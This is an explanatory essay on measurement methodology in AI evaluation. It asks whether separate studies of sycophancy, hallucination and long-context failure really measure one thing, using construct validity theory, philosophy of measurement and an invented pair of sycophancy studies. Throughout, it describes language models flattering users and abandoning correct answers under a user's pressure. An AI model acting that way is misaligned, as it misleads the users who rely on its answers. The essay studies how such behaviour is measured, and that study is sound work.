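# When Two Studies of AI Failure Measure the Same Thing

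## What is being compared when two studies report the same AI failure?

A large language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to write, translate or summarise text. Three of the recurrent failures of such models have their own research literatures. Hallucination is the production of false or misleading information presented as fact. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, even when that means giving inaccurate information. Both definitions stay close to the glossary for policymakers in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Long-context failure is a model's failure to find or use information in a long input when it handles the same information well in a short one. Researchers measure input length in tokens, the words and pieces of words into which a model splits text. The context window is the largest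 number of tokens a model can take in at once, and a model can fail on inputs much shorter than that.

Papers on AI failures often cite each other as confirmation. They commonly describe separate studies as "converging" on hallucination or sycophancy. The claim may well be true, but it doesn't specify what the studies share beyond the name of the failure.

In an invented example, two research teams each publish a paper on sycophancy. The first, the reversal team, asks a model 1,000 general-knowledge questions and keeps the ones it answers correctly. The team replies to each correct answer with "I don't think that's right" and counts how often the model abandons the answer. The second, the praise team, gives a model 500 mediocre student essays, each with the note "I wrote this", and counts the replies that praise an essay more than it deserves. Both teams report a rate of 30%. A year later,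 a survey article cites both papers and concludes that independent studies converge on a sycophancy rate of about 30%.

### The chain from construct to claim

Sycophancy is a construct, something researchers want to learn about but cannot observe directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which anyone can measure. To measure a construct, a team has to choose something countable to stand in for it, and this choice is called the operationalization.

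*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps for benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a fixed scoring rule. Its example is GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark whose construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric, or scoring rule, is an exact match with the correct answer. The score then supports a claim about how well the model reasons. Studies of failures usually also need a baseline and a sample of models, and the two sycophancy papers could differ on any of these points.

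Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish the broad idea behind a word, with its many meanings, from the explicit definition a study needs before it can measure anything. They argue that machine learning researchers often go straight from the broad idea to the test, which makes it hard for others to see which meaning the test measures. The reversal team has in effect defined sycophancy as giving way on facts, and the praise team has defined it as flattery. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) calls roughly these two kinds "substantive" and "social" sycophancy, and adds that the social kind need not involve any change in the model's underlying judgment. A model could therefore praise every essay it receives without ever retracting a correct date.

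Scores on a task also depend on abilities unrelated to the construct. Some of the correct answers in the reversal test will have been lucky guesses, and a model that drops a guess when someone objects is arguably behaving sensibly. In the praise test, a model that cannot tell a mediocre essay from a good one will overpraise mediocre essays no matter who wrote them. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found this problem in BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. One BBQ item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct response is that the question has no answer. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Across 53 models, accuracy rankings on BBQ matched those on reasoning benchmarks more closely than those on other bias benchmarks.

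The metrics also differ. Reversals can be counted with little more than an answer key, but counting unearned praise takes judgment, so the praise team is likely to use an LLM judge, a second language model that reads each reply and scores it. Any leniency in the judge towards warm prose will bias the result.

Even when two teams agree on construct and task, the choice of metric can reverse a finding. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that differ only in what they do when unsure. One admits it, and the other always guesses. Suppose that each can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions, and that the guessing model gets 4 of the remaining 40 right by luck. The guessing model is then more accurate, 64 to 60, but it gives 36 false answers while the other model gives none. Two teams could publish opposite rankings from the same transcripts,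 and both could present them as evidence about hallucination.

The baseline is what a team compares each response with. The reversal team uses the model's first answer. The praise team has at least two options. It can have people grade the essay, or it can give the model the same essay again with the note "a stranger wrote this". A model that is generous to everyone will look highly sycophantic compared with the human grades, but hardly sycophantic compared with its own assessment of the essay attributed to a stranger. Both baselines are defensible, but only the second isolates the effect of the user being the author.

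The sample of models also matters. If the reversal team tested four models from 2024 and the praise team tested six from 2026, the two rates describe different models, and without a single model in common, nobody can check whether the tests would rank models alike.

The last thing being compared is the claim drawn from the results. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, describe a system with a high score on a mathematics benchmark. One reader might conclude that the system solves textbook problems in linear algebra, another that it reasons like an expert mathematician. Claims about failures vary in the same way. The reversal team showed that certain models gave up 30% of their correct answers after one unexplained objection, but the next paper usually cites the much broader claim that "language models are sycophantic." At that level of generality, the two sycophancy papers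 seem to have found the same thing, because the wording leaves out every choice that distinguished them.

### Four things that "converge" can mean

The survey article's sentence is also unclear about what kind of agreement it reports. There are four candidates.

| Kind of agreement | What both studies find | Example from the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The failure occurs | Both teams record some sycophantic replies from every model they test |
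| Size | The failure is equally large | Both teams report a rate of 30% |
| Order | Models or conditions rank alike | The model with the most reversals also gives the most unearned praise |
| Cause | One cause lies behind both results | Training that rewards agreeable replies raises both reversals and praise, and both fall when developers change it |

Agreement that a failure exists is the easiest kind to get. With enough test items, almost any model will produce a few bad replies of almost any sort, so two positive findings are a weak test of whether the studies measured the same failure. The studies can also openly disagree about everything else. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, point to two benchmarks that both detect sycophancy, one of which ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested and the other as the least.

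The similarity between the two rates means less than it appears to. The reversal rate depends on how hard the simulated user pushes, and the praise rate depends on where the judge draws the line between kind and excessive. Either team could probably have moved its figure to 15% or 50% by rewriting one sentence of its instructions. Because the rates are on different scales, they can match by accident, just as a temperature and a humidity reading can both be 30.

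Order agreement is better evidence, since a shared ranking across many models is unlikely to be an accident, but it still does not identify a cause. Both teams might test the same five models and get the same rates from each: 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. Existence, size and order would then all agree. But the reversals might come from patchy factual knowledge, which leaves the weaker models with many lucky guesses to abandon, while the praise comes from an inability to judge writing. The rankings would coincide if both deficits shrank as models became more capable. If a developer then filled the gaps in a model's factual knowledge, its reversals would fall but its unearned praise would not, because the two papers had measured different failures.

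Nor do different results show that the causes differ, because one cause can produce results that disagree in size and order. If training for agreeable replies causes both behaviours, but one developer has since trained its model specifically to hold on to correct answers, that model will do well on the reversal team's test and badly on the praise team's. Cause agreement therefore needs its own evidence, and the most direct evidence comes from changing the supposed cause and checking whether both behaviours change.

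### Construct validity

Psychologists and political scientists have dealt with this sort of problem for decades, because they too study things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality or democracy. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct it is said to measure. Researchers build the case for validity from several kinds of evidence, and five come up most often in the literature on AI.

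A test has face validity if it looks reasonable to someone who reads it. This is easy to check but entirely subjective. Both of the invented sycophancy tests have face validity, which partly explains why they share a name.

A test has content validity if it covers the important parts of the construct. Wallach and colleagues use the example of measuring text that demeans social groups. A team might list linguistic patterns to count, then hear from disabled people that the list leaves out a familiar one, calling them "inspirational". The reversal test has an obvious gap of this kind only if sycophancy includes flattery, so researchers must settle the definition before they can assess content validity.

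A score has predictive validity if it predicts something outside the test. For the reversal test, that something might be how often users of a deployed chatbot argue it out of a correct answer and leave with a wrong one. For AI evaluation in general, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) frames the question as whether a score predicts performance in real deployment.

A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other measures of the same or a similar construct, and discriminant validity if they agree less with measures of different constructs. Both are needed, because a test that correlates with everything has not isolated a particular construct. In the example of demeaning text, Wallach and colleagues suggest comparing the scores with those for hostile text. Nearly identical scores would suggest that the instrument only measures hostility. Completely unrelated scores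 would also be suspicious, since demeaning text is often hostile.

"Convergent" in this technical sense is narrower than "converge" in the survey article. Researchers usually check for it by correlating two measures' scores across many models, which tests whether the measures rank the models in a similar order. Two papers that each report only that a failure exists therefore provide no convergent evidence. The standard procedure also assumes that one of the two measures is already known to be valid. Desai and colleagues note that few benchmarks, if any, have been validated this way, so a new test may agree with an old one that measures the wrong thing.

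Disagreement between two measures is hard to interpret unless the definitions match. Wallach and colleagues reason that if both teams work from one explicit definition and get different results, the problem is in the instruments. If the definitions also differ, the discrepancy may come from the definitions, the instruments or both. Agreement between results must also be hard to interpret when the definitions differ.

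### How often benchmark papers supply what a comparison needs

The review by Bean and colleagues is the largest check so far on whether published work makes these choices visible. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. They narrowed the pool with keyword searches and a language model, and 29 expert reviewers then selected and coded 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models.

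The reviewers found that 78.2% of these papers defined the construct, which Bean and colleagues call the "phenomenon". They judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the term has many competing definitions or no clear one. The appendix's tally for the whole set of papers lists 225 constructs as contested and 203 as widely agreed, so the safest reading is that about half are contested. The reviewers also found that 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Only 35.2% compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar constructs, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

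The 35.2% figure matters most for claims of convergence. In roughly two papers out of three, the original researchers never examined how their results related to those of similar tests. Anyone who later writes that the results converge is making that comparison for the first time, often from the abstracts. The 16.0% figure matters for agreement on size and order, because without error bars a reader cannot tell whether two rates match or whether a ranking would hold in a second run.

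These percentages are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random answers would give. Bean and colleagues describe this as moderate. Agreement was much lower on the items quoted above: 0.317 for whether a definition is contested, 0.305 for evidence of validity and 0.220 for comparison with other benchmarks. It was only 0.073 for whether a paper defines its construct at all. On that question, the two reviewers gave the same answer for 53.7% of the papers, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

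The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and most of its 445 papers test abilities such as reasoning or coding. Benchmarks for alignment, the category closest to sycophancy, make up 8.1%, so studies of failures may do better or worse than the average. The weak agreement over definitions is still informative, because experts given the same paper and the same list of questions often disagreed about whether the paper explained what it was measuring.

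## What would make two measures measures of one thing?

Two research teams can agree on the wording of a definition and still study different things, because the same words can cover both. Psychologists have terms for the two mistakes that come from trusting names. Edward Thorndike, in *An Introduction to the Theory of Mental and Social Measurements* (1904), warned against the jingle fallacy of assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. Truman Kelley, in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927), added the jangle fallacy of assuming that two things differ because their names do. Kelley's example was intelligence and school achievement, which schools treated as separate facts about a child although the tests largely measured the same thing.

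The invented survey article commits the jingle fallacy if reversals and unearned praise share only the word "sycophancy". Researchers would commit the jangle fallacy if one team counted abandoned answers as sycophancy, another counted the same answers as "low confidence", and both assumed they had found separate failures.

To avoid both mistakes, researchers need a standard of sameness that doesn't depend on names. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several, and two pairs of measures show where these standards differ. The easy pair is a mercury thermometer, in which the mercury expands as it warms, and a platinum thermometer, in which the electrical resistance of a wire rises. Almost nobody doubts that both measure temperature. The hard pair is the reversal test, in which a user objects to a correct answer, and a hint test, in which the user suggests a wrong answer while asking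 the question ("I think it's Lyon, but I'm not sure"). The hint test's score is how often the model adopts a wrong answer that it avoids without the hint. Both tests might measure a tendency to give way to a user.

### One procedure, one concept

The strictest standard came from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won a Nobel Prize for work on high pressures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts how he reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, at which all the known gauges broke down. He had to devise new ones, and so had to ask what "pressure" meant where no old gauge worked. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he concluded that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" for measuring it, so two procedures give two concepts. For Bridgman, the length of a table measured with a ruler and the distance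 to the moon measured by timing a light beam are, strictly speaking, different kinds of length.

Bridgman let two procedures share a name only if their results match, within experimental error, wherever both work. Even then, he regarded the shared name as a practical convenience. The mercury and platinum thermometers meet this condition. Their readings match in a warm bath, but mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so the two can't be compared below that temperature.

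A match is harder to define for the two tests of whether a model gives way than for two thermometers. Two thermometers can be put in the same bath, but one test presents a hint before the model answers and the other presents an objection afterward. Even if a team ran both tests on the same model with the same questions, the two rates would be on different scales, so there would be no reason to expect them to be equal.

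The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that Bridgman's rule would multiply concepts without end. Bridgman himself wondered whether it matters how a physicist with a metre stick boards a moving streetcar. Under his rule, challenging a model with "I don't think that's right" and with "Are you sure?" would measure two different tendencies, and no researcher could make a general claim about any model. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that if a procedure defines its concept, nobody can sensibly ask whether the procedure is valid. The concern that the bias benchmark BBQ may largely measure reasoning would then be ruled out by definition.

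Bridgman later conceded that "synonymous" went too far. His caution survives as the rule that researchers should treat two procedures as measuring two things until someone shows otherwise. Matching numbers alone aren't enough to show this. *Operationism again*, an essay on Bridgman's legacy, points out that a match means little without an underlying concept that relates the two procedures.

### A place in a network of laws

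Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used the term nomological network for the laws in a theory that connect a construct to observations and to other constructs. On their account, two very different procedures measure the same thing if the network ties both to the same construct, even without Bridgman's direct comparison. For example, physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a room, although the two measuring procedures never overlap, because the theory of heat covers both.

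Their account also explains how a measure can become better than the standard it was first checked against. People originally judged heat by touch. The height of a mercury column roughly matched those judgements, observers agreed well on the readings, and a given material melted at nearly the same reading each time. Later, the kinetic theory of molecules in motion explained why mercury expands with heat, and by then scientists trusted the thermometer over touch.

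For giving way, a simple network might contain four predictions. The tendency should grow when developers reward replies that users like, and when the user claims to be an expert. It should shrink when the model has strong evidence for its answer, and it should have little to do with the subject of the question. Predictions of no relationship matter as much as the others. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of anxiety that correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The near-absence of those last two correlations makes it fairly safe to reject the rival idea that the test measures academic ambition. If reversals and adopted hints both fitted all four predictions, there would be good reason to think the two tests measure one construct. If only reversals rose when the user claimed expertise, the case would be much weaker.

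This account is weak because few networks are so well developed. Cronbach and Meehl admit that when many connections are missing, the construct's meaning stays loose. They add that people who accept different networks can't share a validation. Someone who uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault will reject a test for the same reasons that someone who includes repressed hostility accepts it. Researchers who disagree about whether flattery is sycophancy are in the same position. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists have followed the advice to quantify these networks, and that the validity of many popular measures is unknown as a result.

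A network can also be well supported and wrong. *Truth and evidence in validity theory* (2013) replies to the testing theorist Michael Kane, who holds that validity depends on how well evidence supports an interpretation. The paper uses the example of phlogiston, a substance that many eighteenth-century chemists believed burning materials released. By Kane's standard, measurements of phlogiston might have been valid at the time, although phlogiston does not exist. Cronbach and Meehl face a similar difficulty. They accept that researchers adopt a construct without ever proving it correct, which is a sensible view of what researchers can know but does not explain what would make them right.

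### A common cause

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. No test is valid for measuring phlogiston, because phlogiston doesn't exist. By the same definition, two tests measure the same thing if variation in one attribute causes variation in both sets of scores. Mercury and platinum thermometers both measure temperature, because warmer water makes the mercury expand and raises the platinum's resistance, whatever anyone believes about heat.

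Borsboom makes an earlier version of the argument in his doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. He separates validity, which a test either has or lacks, from validation, the work of finding out whether the test has it. Correlations and networks are part of validation, so the reversal and praise tests could rank models identically and still measure different things.

Taken literally, the definition is too broad. Ice cream sales rise because the weather gets hotter, so they would count as a valid measure of temperature. The reversal test would be a valid measure of both giving way and factual knowledge, since both influence the score. Borsboom offers a partial answer, which is that validity concerns only whether a test measures an attribute, and how well it does so is a separate question for statisticians.

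Cronbach and Meehl show how to calculate a minimum for the share of a test's reliable variation that is irrelevant to what the test is meant to measure. Suppose a test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition excludes knowledge. The square of the correlation is 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the test is irrelevant to creativity. Researchers could make the same calculation for reversal scores and factual knowledge, but only after deciding that a model dropping a lucky guess does not count as giving way.

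Borsboom concedes that the claim that an attribute exists is difficult to prove or refute. If separate internal representations produce a model's reversals and its adopted hints, there may be no single attribute for the two tests to measure.

The answer may also depend on whether researchers compare several models or study one. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden warn in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that what causes differences between people need not operate within any one person. Similarly, one model might reverse more answers than another because its developer rewarded agreeable replies more heavily, while which answers either model reverses might depend on how often the relevant fact appeared in its training data. A study of 50 models and a study of 50 questions put to one model could then both be right but identify different causes of the "same" failure.

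### Replacing one test with another

Many people who use tests only want to know whether one can replace another. Cronbach and Meehl mention a multiple-choice spelling test that replaces dictation. A nurse checking for fever can use either the mercury or the platinum thermometer, but an engineer checking a furnace can't use the mercury one, because mercury boils at about 357 °C. A pragmatist would therefore call two measures the same only for a stated purpose. A developer choosing between two versions of a chatbot could run the hint test alone if both tests always favoured the same version.

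Cronbach and Meehl set a high bar for substituting one score for another. The two must correlate so closely that neither has any appreciable reliable variation of its own. A correlation of 0.9 still leaves 19% of the variance in one score unexplained by the other, since 0.9 squared is 0.81. Some of that is noise, and the rest may matter as soon as conditions change. If the developer trains the next version to withstand objections, reversals may fall while adopted hints stay where they were, which the earlier correlation would not have predicted. A pragmatist can fairly reply that new conditions call for a new check, but the developer still has to recognise when conditions have changed in a way that matters, and knowing what causes the scores helps with that.

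For claims of convergence, the causal account therefore best explains what makes two measures measures of one thing, and networks of predictions supply most of the evidence that they are. Replaceability is enough for a narrow decision, such as which chatbot to release, but it can't support the claim that two papers have found the same failure.

### Can laboratories with different protocols study one phenomenon?

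The philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward gave the classic reason to think that different measures can measure one thing. In *Saving the Phenomena* (1988), they distinguish data from phenomena. Data are the records that a particular procedure produces, such as a series of thermometer readings taken as a sample of lead melts. The readings vary because each also depends on the instrument, the purity of the sample and the observer's eyesight. The phenomenon is the stable fact that the readings are evidence for, in this case that lead melts at about 327 °C. Theories explain phenomena rather than individual readings. Very different data can be evidence for the same phenomenon. For example, physicists at one laboratory found evidence for weak neutral currents, a type of interaction between particles, in photographs of particle tracks, while those at another found it with electronic detectors.

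In these terms, a reversal rate is data, and a tendency to give way is the supposed phenomenon. Two teams can study one tendency with different prompts, as long as the tendency stays the same when the prompts change.

Sullivan (2009), in *The multiplicity of experimental protocols*, doubts that researchers can take such stability for granted. Her subject is the neuroscience of learning and memory, and her argument runs roughly as follows:

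1. A laboratory defines the effect it studies through its protocol, which specifies how to produce the effect, what to measure, and how large a change counts as detecting it.
2. Protocols differ between laboratories, at least subtly, and mostly for idiosyncratic reasons.
3. A result directly supports a claim about the effect that one laboratory produced with its own protocol.
4. To extend the result to another laboratory, or to memory in general, researchers need a reason to think that both protocols produce the same effect.
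5. Philosophers who describe neuroscience as a unified science have overlooked the differences and have not given that reason.

She concludes that the evidence does not support the unity these philosophers describe. Laboratories that all say they study "memory" may not be studying one phenomenon.

One of her cases is an experiment by Kogan and colleagues on social memory in mice. They placed a young mouse in an adult's cage for two minutes, took it out, and returned it 24 hours later. An observer with a stopwatch timed how long the adult spent sniffing, licking, grooming or closely following the visitor. Normal adults spent less time investigating the visitor the second time. Adults that lacked two forms of a protein called CREB investigated it for as long as they had the first time, and Kogan and colleagues concluded that these mice had failed to form a long-term memory. For Sullivan, the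 finding explains the behaviour in that laboratory, but it does not automatically explain what another laboratory observes with a different protocol, or social memory in general.

The first premise fits the reversal test closely. The team produces the effect by raising an objection, measures the model's next answer, and decides what counts as giving way. A reply such as "You may be right, but I still think it was 1815" counts as a reversal under one rule but not another.

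The fourth premise is the easiest to dispute. If every difference in protocol raised a serious doubt, no laboratory could confirm another's result, and Hempel's complaint about endless concepts would apply again. Most differences probably don't matter, and researchers can test a suspicious one by changing only that. Differences can even strengthen a case when the results agree, since an error peculiar to one method is unlikely to explain results from another. The philosopher Carl Craver, whose account Sullivan criticises, argues that several fields can contribute to one explanation of a mechanism without running the same experiment, because each field's findings limit what the final explanation can contain.

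These replies weaken the argument less than they seem to. Each works only if someone has checked that the differences are harmless or that the findings concern one mechanism, and Sullivan finds that check missing. Her later paper, *Understanding stability in cognitive neuroscience through Hacking's lens*, examines the sources of instability in research on rodent behaviour and recent grassroots collaborations among researchers. Researchers studying AI failures have the advantage that they can give the same model both protocols from an identical starting point. This isn't possible with a mouse, which can meet the same stranger for the first time only once.

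### Is a model's tendency stable enough to measure?

Small changes to a prompt often change a language model's score, so the score may not reflect any underlying tendency. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, notes that seemingly minor details of an experiment can drastically affect whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. He also warns against applying tests designed for one kind of subject to another. For example, a dog would score zero on a written intelligence test because it can't read.

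Cronbach and Meehl discuss the same problem in people. Scores on a personality test change when the instructions change from "tell the truth" to "make yourself look good to an employer". If a passing influence moves scores over a wide range, they argue, that limits how far a score can reflect someone's typical behaviour. They also say that the theory of the construct determines how much stability to expect. A glass that survives a tap but shatters under a hammer is equally fragile in both cases. Likewise, a model's tendency to abandon answers may be stable even if it abandons more of them under heavier pressure.

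The more useful test is whether differences between models persist when the wording changes. Suppose a team tries five objections, from mild to forceful. One model abandons 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of its correct answers, and another abandons 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. Neither model has a single true reversal rate, but the difference between them is stable because the second abandons 10 percentage points more under every wording. If the models' order changed from one wording to the next, the team would only have evidence of how they react to particular sentences.

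In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) recommend the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, which falls when one version of a test gives higher scores overall than another. An ordinary correlation is unaffected by such shifts. By the rule of thumb they cite, 0.75 is good and 0.90 is excellent. The example above would get about 0.17, although all five wordings rank the two models the same way. A low value is a problem for anyone who wants to report a rate, but the versions can still agree on how models rank.

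A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. Li and colleagues built eight versions of a measure of gratitude in online comments, with small technical differences, and agreement between the versions was high, at 0.85. In a separate analysis, features meant to capture a comment's topic explained 78% of the variance in a gratitude score. This is weak evidence that the score mostly tracks topic, because the features probably contained much of the gratitude itself. They came from the words in the comments, and the comments that scored highest included "Thanks!!" and "Thank you!".

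### How often papers check

*The Proxy Presumption* also reports that papers rarely supply the evidence these accounts call for. Li and colleagues coded 17 influential papers from leading language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, all of which proposed ways to measure abstract social constructs such as political ideology or hate.

| Evidence | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
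| Stability of the measure | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Convergent validity | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Discriminant validity | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Prediction of an outside outcome | 1 | 3 | 13 |

To get full marks for convergent validity, a paper had to show that its scores agreed with a completely independent, established measure of the same construct. Only one paper did, and it measured uptake, which is how far teachers build on what their students say. Even that mark looks generous, because according to the coding notes the paper's measure matched "indicators expected to track uptake", which is a looser standard. Most of the partial marks went to papers that compared their measure with a related proxy or an adjacent task.

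The sample is small, and its papers measure social constructs in text, not failures of language models. Li and colleagues leave double-coding by independent raters to future work, so nobody knows how closely a second reader would agree. Even so, the gap between the first two rows is wide enough to matter. Researchers in the sample usually showed that their measure gave consistent results, but almost never showed that it agreed with an independent measure of the same construct.

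Li and colleagues warn that two papers on "bias" can seem to build on each other while measuring different mixtures of bias, topic and style. They call this the jangle fallacy, citing Kelley, but the usual term is the jingle fallacy, because the papers use the same name for what may be different things.

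## How much does agreement between different studies prove?

Scientists usually trust a result more if they can reach it in several ways, because methods with different weaknesses are unlikely to share an error. Anyone who cites the reversal and praise studies as confirmation of each other relies on this reasoning. It works only if the two methods have independent errors and measure the same thing, and researchers have to establish each condition separately.

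### The case for varied evidence

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if several independent ways of deriving or measuring it agree. His argument borrows from the theory of reliable machines. If a conclusion depends on three steps in a row, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, all three steps will be right only about 51% of the time. If three independent methods each support the conclusion, and each has a 20% chance of being faulty, all three will be faulty only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if that 20% chance comes from a single flaw shared by all three methods, they will all be faulty 20% of the time, and the second and third methods add no support.

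Wimsatt's procedure has four steps: collect independent methods, look for what stays the same across them, find out how far the sameness extends and what it depends on, and explain the cases where it breaks down. The invented survey article stopped after the second step, reporting two matching rates without examining the conditions under which they would stop matching.

*Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena* (Kuorikoski and Marchionni, 2016) explains why agreement of this kind counts as evidence. It defines triangulation as applying several methods to one property, and argues that this is valuable because it controls for the errors peculiar to each method. On its account, two methods are independent if, once someone knows the truth, learning that one method got it right doesn't help them predict whether the other did. For example, a badly printed scale on a mercury thermometer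 doesn't make a loose wire in a platinum thermometer any more likely, so if both read 40 °C in the same water, the water is probably at 40 °C.

The philosopher Robert Hudson objects that if one method is reliable, nobody needs the others, and if none is reliable, adding more bad methods doesn't help. Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that reliability comes in degrees. Suppose two methods each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. When the methods agree, they are right about 84% of the time, so their agreement is useful evidence even though neither method is good.

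### Independence has to be shown

Wimsatt warns of "illusory robustness", which arises when researchers wrongly assume that their methods are independent. *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (Stegenga 2009) gives the example of the mesosome, a supposed structure in bacteria. It appeared in electron microscope samples prepared in several ways, but biologists now regard it as an artefact. Historians and philosophers still dispute the details, but the case illustrates how different techniques can support a mistake.

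Stegenga also cites the philosopher William Bechtel's point that scientists often calibrate a new technique against an existing one. The two then agree partly because someone adjusted the new one until they did. Similarly, if a team rewrites its LLM judge's instructions until the scores match those of an older judge, the match is no longer independent evidence that either judge is right.

Agreement between two methods isn't necessarily strong evidence just because the methods look different. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon argue that methods can rely on different materials, assumptions or theories without their results being probabilistically independent. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier conclude from a formal analysis that "more varied evidence confirms more strongly" is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions.

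Kuorikoski and Marchionni accept that independence is rarely complete, but they deny that researchers need a general test for it, because people can learn about particular errors case by case. Neuroscientists long doubted functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood, as a measure of brain activity because nobody fully understood the physics of its signal. An experiment convinced them by showing a reliable connection between electrical stimulation of a macaque's brain and the resulting images. A team that doubts an LLM judge can run a similar test by including replies that the team has made more or less flattering and checking whether the scores change accordingly.

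Changing a minor detail of a study controls only for errors connected with that detail. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach discusses the jittery motion of pollen grains in water, which physicists eventually explained by collisions with molecules. Repeating the observation with another kind of pollen rules out a peculiarity of the first kind as the cause, but it doesn't rule out a "vital force" present in all pollen. Similarly, if the reversal team replaced its history questions with geography questions and got the same rate, that would rule out a peculiarity of the history questions, but lucky guesses would still inflate both results.

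### Independent errors do not make a shared target

Two methods can have completely independent errors and still measure different things. A thermometer and a barometer have unrelated faults, and on some days both give high readings, but those readings don't confirm each other. Triangulation, as Kuorikoski and Marchionni define it, assumes that several methods measure the same property, so it can't be used to show that they do.

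They add that how independent two methods are can depend on what is being measured. Their example is fMRI and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks the tiny currents in communicating nerve cells. The two methods measure different physical processes, so they are fairly independent as measures of which brain area is active. They are much less independent as measures of what the brain is doing, such as remembering or deciding, because both then rely on the same assumptions about which area does what.

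Two LLM judges from different developers might make unrelated mistakes about whether a reply contains praise. But if the teams using them copied the same instructions for deciding when praise is excessive, a fault in those instructions would affect both judges. Their agreement would then be good evidence that the replies contain praise, but poor evidence that the praise is excessive.

The more two tests differ, the less likely they are to share an error, but the more likely they are to measure different things. The reversal test with a reworded objection almost certainly measures the same thing as the original and shares most of its errors. The praise test shares few of those errors, but the survey article only assumed that it measures the same thing.

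### What an agreement is worth in numbers

Bayes' rule, which describes how much an observation should change someone's confidence in a claim, can put numbers on the difference between kinds of agreement. Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.5 that the reversal and praise tests share a construct. The new probability is the chance of the observation if the tests share a construct, divided by the sum of that chance and the chance of the same observation if they don't. All the chances below are invented.

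| Observation | Chance if shared | Chance if not shared | New probability of a shared construct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests find a high rate | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Both tests rank five models identically, and unrelated tests would rank them at random | 0.5 | 1/120 | 0.98 |
| Both tests rank five models identically, and both rankings could merely follow model size | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.63 |

High rates in both studies are only weak evidence that they measure the same thing, because high rates were likely whether or not they do. An identical ranking is much stronger evidence. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so two unrelated tests would match only once in 120 tries if every order were equally likely. Two tests of the same construct would match only half the time, since noise can swap models with similar scores. On these figures, about 35 independent agreements on high rates would provide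 as much evidence as one identical ranking.

The third row describes a more realistic situation, in which larger models may do better on both tests for unrelated reasons. The identical ranking then raises the probability only to 0.63. Even if the reader sees only a one-in-ten chance that size explains a match between unrelated tests, and otherwise expects a random order, the result is about 0.93 instead of 0.98. Researchers can try to remove the influence of size statistically, but they need scores from enough models to do so.

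Lykken (1968), in *Statistical Significance in Psychological Research*, argues that a prediction that specifies only a direction, such as "these two things are positively correlated", has close to an even chance of coming true when the theory behind it is false, because almost everything in psychology correlates slightly with everything else. Lykken guesses that supposedly unrelated variables typically correlate at about 0.20. If so, a researcher with 100 participants would have about a one-in-four chance of a statistically significant result in the predicted direction, even if the theory were worthless.

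Lykken's remedy is to derive several separate predictions from a theory and test them all. If five independent predictions each give only the direction of a result, all five would be right by luck about 3% of the time. He concedes that predictions from one theory are seldom fully independent, since researchers often test them on the same sample with the same background assumptions.

### How AI studies could agree for the wrong reason

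Studies of language models could agree without measuring the same thing for several reasons, one of which is that they use the same LLM judge. Suppose two teams study different kinds of flattery, and the true rates are 4% and 8%. Both use a judge that catches every flattering reply but also flags a quarter of the innocent ones. The teams will report 28% and 31%. These results look like a replication even though one true rate is twice the other, mostly because of the judge's false alarms. Using a second judge would help only if it made different errors.

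Teams also reuse datasets. If two studies of hallucination use the same questions and the answer key is wrong for 5% of them, both studies will count correct answers to those questions as hallucinations. If many models were trained on some of the questions, both studies will also overstate how much those models know. A second study on the same questions can still catch a programming error in the first, but it can't show that the result would hold for other questions.

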